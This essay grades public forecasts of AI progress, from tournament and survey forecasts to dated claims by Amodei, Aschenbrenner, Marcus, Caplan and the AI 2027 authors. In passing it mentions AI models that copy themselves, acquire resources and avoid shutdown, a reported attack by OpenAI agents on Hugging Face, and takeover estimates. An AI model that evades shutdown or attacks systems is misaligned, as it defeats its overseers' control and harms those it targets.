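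Forecasters also had to predict when AI would match them at forecasting. The institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares models with superforecasters on real questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute reported average Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the 0.020 gap in about 15 months, so the institute projected parity for late 2026.

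Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to beat the human mark by 2028, and objects to how the institute summarised the findings. Later in 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the models had probably caught up. Straight-line extrapolation had again predicted well. The superforecasters may still be right, because they forecast when AI would beat the human mark, not when it would match it. Parity also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting.

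### When enthusiasts forecast AI

Most of these forecasters had no particular stake in rapid progress. The AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, surveyed a very different group. Around the end of 2024, it collected forecasts of what AI would do in 2025 from 421 people, recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that almost three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The group shared much of the insiders' outlook, though they were not insiders in the strict sense.

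| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
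| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These enthusiasts predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the superforecasters of 2022, although they were forecasting only a year ahead. Their one clear overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. Epoch AI doubted this, citing an error rate of 5% to 10%. But OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had tests that rejected correct answers. A model that solved every problem correctly might then score only about 84%, which is below the forecast. Enthusiasts who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

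Outside the benchmarks, the forecasters were less accurate, and their errors went in both directions. They expected about half the revenue the companies earned. Part of this error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that revenue had reached $6.4 billion by December. But many forecasters also seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

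The forecasts overestimated public concern. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem rose by less than 0.2 percentage points, although half of American adults told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. A person can worry about AI when a pollster mentions it and still put prices or immigration first, which people who think about AI all day may find hard to imagine.

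The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, averaging 0.26, which is no better than forecasting 50% each time. Many forecasters had argued that models could not devise truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training. With only three questions, all closely related, the average is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill.

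### Better at scores than at consequences

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI benchmark scores. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were further off than AI experts. People who already expected rapid progress came closest, though they answered easier, one-year questions. This supports the insiders' claim that others underestimate the pace of improvement, but it doesn't establish that ignorance is the cause, because many of the forecasters who were wrong were well informed and had read each other's arguments.

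Benchmarks are also unusually easy to forecast. Forecasters can extrapolate from past scores, and developers work directly to raise the next ones. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench gives clear feedback and rarely requires doing several jobs at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Revenue depends on customers, public concern depends on what else is in the news, and a risk rating depends on a company's judgment of its own product. Someone who correctly predicts next year's FrontierMath score has learned very little about any of these.

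In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate participants were about as worried about human extinction as the rest. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. The institute's research director says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the two groups largely came to understand each other's arguments.

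The institute then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. One was an independent body such as METR finding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that if it happened they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Learning whether even the most useful of these events had happened would, on average, narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the worried group put the chance of a disaster of this general kind over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%.

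## Dated predictions by named insiders and sceptics

Panels and tournaments pool forecasts from people who are mostly unknown to the public. News reports quote individuals, usually the heads of AI companies or their best-known critics, and each side tends to remember the other's failed predictions. A fair comparison requires choosing predictions by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out.

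The table below applies the same criteria to insiders and sceptics. Each prediction must be public, give a date or period, and concern something an outsider can check. Its deadline must have passed, or events must already show which way it is going. The table also includes two undated claims by sceptics. One said that something could never happen, so a single counterexample refutes it, and the other described a trend under way at the time. The table excludes Aschenbrenner's remark that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" because he gave no probability and 2027 has not arrived.

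The first eight rows come from insiders, former insiders and a group led by one. The last five come from people who expected less of AI.

| Who | When | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | 2016 | AI will beat radiologists within five years, perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train and hire them | Wrong |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, will fall "in the next generation or two" of models | Scores rose from 60% to 94% | Right |
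| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI will bring big tech companies over $100 billion a year by 2025/26 | OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $105 billion in August 2026 | Depends on the reading |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | It was not | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | About half at Anthropic after seven months | Wrong |
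| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Wrong, too high |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The leading company will have $18 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Right, slightly low |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic | 2025 | Models will work alone for eight hours by mid-2026 | About 12 hours at 50% success, 3 hours at 80% | Right at 50% success |
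| Yann LeCun, Meta | January 2022 | No model trained on text will ever learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | ChatGPT could answer this within a year | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus | March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Test scores rose steeply, reliability more slowly | Wrong on capability |
| Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | 2022 | At most one of several AI milestones will be reached by January 2026 | One of the two later expected to lose | Probably wrong |
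| Bryan Caplan | Early 2023 | No AI will get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029 | GPT-4 got A's on two within months | Almost certainly wrong |
| Gary Marcus | 2025 | No system will do more than four of a set list of tasks by the end of 2025 | None did | Right |

### Aschenbrenner on machines and on governments

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology have held up much better than his forecasts about politics. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 60% on GPQA Diamond when his essays appeared, and that GPT-5 later scored 88.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3%. Aschenbrenner also argued that a shortage of electricity would hold back American AI more than a shortage of chips, and that companies would turn to natural gas despite their climate pledges. Meta has since ordered ten gas plants for one planned site in Louisiana.

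He expected the US government to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, and to tighten its controls on chip exports. The deadline for the national project has not yet passed, but the government has loosened export controls. It scrapped one set of rules in May 2025, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25% share of the revenue.

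Dubach gives Aschenbrenner special credit for predicting models that spend longer computing before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that April, and the company was almost certainly developing the method by then, so his prediction may reflect inside knowledge more than the careful reading of public trends that he recommended.

Aschenbrenner may also have been right for a different reason from the one he stressed. He expected growth in computing power and more efficient algorithms each to multiply a model's effective computing power by about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) every year, or by about ten together. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which covers changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent. AGI Friday found GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointing and the reasoning model o3 a great leap,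 and wondered whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if all the gain came from unhobbling. This part of his forecast is harder to extend, because nobody has as long a trendline for unhobbling as for computing power.

Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2025/2026 AI would "drive $100B+ annual revenues for big tech companies". He was right if he meant the industry as a whole, since OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure in the summer of 2026, but wrong if he meant each large company, since no single AI developer was close to it.

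### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

The writers of the *AI 2027* scenario gave numbers precise enough to grade, and then graded them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the results as a pace of progress, where 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario. In its simplest form:

pace = actual change / predicted change over the same period

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation six months after publication, at about a third of the predicted pace.

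Across all the measures, the group put the pace at roughly 65%, giving equal weight to each category of prediction. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The group sensibly chose to weight by category because computing power matters less than what the models can do with it. Still, critics and admirers of the predictions could cite figures about 20 points apart.

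In the scenario, AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. At 0.65 times that pace, this would take 32 to 49 months, putting it between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A later update put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. Part of the rise probably comes from the group dropping its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench forecast, one of its worst. Dropping them is reasonable for a running estimate of the current pace, but it means the two figures alone don't show that events sped up.

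The group also disclosed an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. METR's 80% time horizon has grown at 1.04 times the pace that the group says its model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph. A strict grader would use the second figure, since readers saw the published graph. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts pointed to a score of only 17% on the measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the scenario's writers replied that the score was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up that existed at the start.

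It is also debatable how far the year 2027 was a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said the dates in AI 2027 were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, the group's rough median for a superhuman programmer was 2028. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Judging the group by the year in its title therefore tests a bolder claim than it made, though the group did choose the title.

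### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made his best-known prediction on 10 March 2025. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure, so people who took this as a prediction of mass redundancies within the year misunderstood him.

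Amodei did not say whose code he meant when he predicted that AI would write 90% of it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) applied the prediction only to Anthropic's own code, the most generous reading, and still judged it false. Seven months after the speech, AI was writing closer to 50% of the lines the company merged into its software, although a minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei had meanwhile told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams".

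Later figures narrowed the gap. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave a company-wide range of 70% to 90% in January 2026. Soon afterwards, in Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei said that Anthropic had reached 90%, and called it "a very weak criterion". Anthropic's published figure for May 2026, 14 months after the speech, was "more than 80%". That does not rule out 90%, but the company would probably have said so if it had passed 90%.

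For programmers in general, the prediction was far off. In DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report*, developers estimated that AI had written 27.4% of their merged code. DX, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, reported in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) that the share rose steeply by the second quarter. Public records give a much lower figure. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, searched the changes to 5,682 widely used open-source projects for explicit signs of AI involvement. The share of changes with such signs rose elevenfold, from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures are minimums, because programmers need not disclose that they used AI.

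Redwood Research also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. If his midpoint was four and a half months, he implied about a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of failure. One way to compare two forecasters is to take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened. Someone who had put failure at 75% would beat Amodei by log₂(0.75/0.35), or 1.1 bits, which is close to the advantage Redwood claimed for its own view. A forecaster gains one bit by correctly predicting a coin toss with certainty when the other forecaster gave even odds. One such result is a reason to doubt Amodei's next date a little, but not a good reason to dismiss him.

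Redwood's greater complaint was that he did not plainly admit the miss. The criticism carries some weight because Redwood is not an AI sceptic. The same post puts the chance that AI systems take over the world within ten years at about 20%.

### Radiologists, and a date that moved

Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, was working at Google when he told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Software has since become good at finding particular problems in scans. But radiologists also choose which scans to take, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result, and hospitals still compete to hire them. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images. His record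 on that narrower claim is better, but his advice was about careers, and a student who followed it would have given up a profession that was short of people.

In 2024 Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* rates that claim as mostly false. In 2025 Musk made a stronger claim and extended the deadline by a year, saying that superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure".

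### "Never", and "a wall"

LeCun's example came from a podcast interview in January 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He described an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however large. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could say what would happen to the object. Even if later models learned the answer from the interview, they still learned it from text. LeCun was also an insider, so his mistake counts against insiders as much as sceptics.

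Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in *Nautilus* in March 2022. He opened with Hinton's remark about radiologists and pointed out that AI had not yet replaced any of them. The title was wrong about future capabilities. Three months later, Minerva scored far higher than earlier models on the MATH benchmark, and measures of capability have climbed ever since. But Marcus spent much of the essay arguing that deep learning was too unreliable where errors have serious consequences, and that developers should combine it with programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules. GPT-6 Astra's proofs relied on something similar, a neural network working with a proof checker.

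His yearly predictions have done better. For 2024 he expected several models at about the level of GPT-4, a price war and no reliable way to stop models inventing facts, which is a fair description of that year. He also expected no massive advance, which is harder to grade because o1 appeared that autumn. For 2025 he predicted that AGI would not arrive, and that no single system would do more than four of the tasks he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do one of them, the test of reading comprehension.

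Predictions that something won't happen yet are easier to get right than they look. Assuming no change also worked well in the 2022 tournament. Marcus deserves credit for making checkable claims and for being right while company leaders were promising otherwise. It would take harder questions to show that he forecasts better than someone who always says "not yet".

### Caplan's exams

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 exam in labour economics, and it got a D. He then bet Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would earn A's on five of six exams by 30 January 2029. In *AI Bet*, he argued mainly from general scepticism about new technology rather than from how language models work. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and thought that enthusiasm for AI looked like "a mass hysteria".

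Three months after the first test, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100. According to Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, that was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan first suspected that the model had seen his blog post about the exam, so he gave it one from a new course that had no earlier exams. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that the model got the highest mark of all. The new exam was a good control for memorisation, and few public sceptics have tested their own doubts so directly.

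People often describe the bet as lost, but it runs until 2029, and a prediction market still listed it as open in February 2025, with a 7% chance for Caplan. Barnett himself was cautious at first. When he graded GPT-4's answers to the first exam, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he was not yet sure that the model could win. The arithmetic bears him out. If a model has a 70% chance of an A on each exam, independently, its chance of getting at least five out of six is

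6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.42

At 90% per exam, the probability rises to 0.89. The models of 2026 are so much stronger than GPT-4 that Caplan's remaining chance must be very small. His base rate may still be sound for companies' promises about a technology, but it poorly predicted whether a model would pass an exam.

Barnett had earlier bet on slow progress as well. In 2022 he and Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by January 2026. The prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists among those milestones a score above 90% on MATH, which models passed by early 2025. A commenter on the market's page, evidently one of the two, concedes that "my AI timelines were simply too long" and adds that extrapolating past trends would have shown they could expect to lose unless progress slowed sharply.

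### Whether the errors follow a pattern

All five sceptical predictions in the table concern what AI can do, and four of them have failed or are heading that way. Many people suspect that sceptics go wrong mainly about capability, and insiders mainly about dates, adoption and jobs. The four predictions fit the first half of that suspicion, but the table contains no sceptical predictions about jobs or adoption, so it cannot show that sceptics do better on those subjects.

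The second half fits only in part. The insiders' four clear failures all came from expecting something too soon, but two of them, Musk's claim and the SWE-bench score, were about capability. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated revenue, and the enthusiasts surveyed for 2025 underestimated it by much more, so insiders do not always overestimate how quickly customers will come. The table's only prediction about jobs is Hinton's. Amodei's warning of 10% to 20% unemployment covers a period ending around 2030.

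Kokotajlo's earlier record fits the suspected pattern better. In 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, he described what he expected of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists his misses. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, a capability he had not expected until 2025. He also expected a social effect too soon, a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not materialise.

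The accuracy of these predictions seems to depend more on their form than on who made them. Forecasts that extended a measured trend by a year or two were mostly close. Sweeping claims by both insiders and sceptics failed, whether they said that AI would surpass every human by the following year or that it would never learn some ordinary fact. This pattern is only a suggestion, because with 13 predictions, two or three different choices would change the counts.

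The insiders' early dates seem to contradict the tournaments, where forecasters mostly expected too little of AI. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor grades, nine overestimated AI progress, one underestimated it, one was partly right and one, Marcus's, was correct. The likely explanation is that tournament forecasters must answer the organisers' questions, while people who post predictions choose their own, and someone who expects an uneventful year has little to post. Taylor makes the same point about her convenience sample.

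### How graders can tilt the record

Nearly everyone who grades these predictions has taken a side in the debate. The AI Futures Project grades its own predictions, though it shows its calculations and has reported unflattering results. A co-author of Kokotajlo's next forecast reviewed his 2021 one, declaring "He got it all right" before listing the exceptions. Readers can guard against this bias by checking the original words and numbers, which matter more than the grader's overall verdict.

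Graders can also change the claim they are grading. Taylor marks Amodei's prediction as false "in the relevant sense" because, Taylor argues, the number of lines is not a relevant measure. But Amodei's words most plainly refer to the number of lines. The verdict was right for September 2025, but by Taylor's reasoning the prediction would have been false even if AI had written every line.

The Information asked Claude to assess the prediction by Anthropic's own chief executive. Claude's answer was an "F" and an estimate that 20% to 25% of the code in finished products was AI-generated. The answer summarises industry surveys and is only as reliable as they are.

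Vague wording makes predictions by sceptics, as well as those by insiders, hard to prove wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary happens" and that AI will not be "meaningfully self-improving". Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic says that Claude leads part of its AI research. Readers could still disagree about whether either forecast has failed, depending on how they interpret the quoted phrases.

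### Bets still open

A good bet avoids this problem by fixing the terms, or at least the judge, in advance. Marcus and Brundage's list of tasks runs to the end of 2027. One task is to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check. This looked remote when they drew up the list, but much less so after the Lean proofs of 2026. Other tasks require writing good enough to win major prizes, and no model has publicly come close to that.

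Besiroglu had bet on slow progress in 2022, but in 2025 he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to produce number theory papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. He described the odds as three to one in his favour. If that means he stands to win three times what he risks, the bet was worth taking at any probability above 25%, so it does not show that he thought success likely. The cost limit is unlikely to decide the bet, because GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts on Erdős's problems each cost less than $1,400.

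In another bet, for $1,000, the two sides agreed that Litt will say on 31 December 2030 whether AI has produced any "interesting" mathematical research. They did not try to define "interesting".

The most ambitious insider forecast is due sooner. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less definite at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that it would happen in two to four years. He said people would laugh at him for the next ten years if it didn't.
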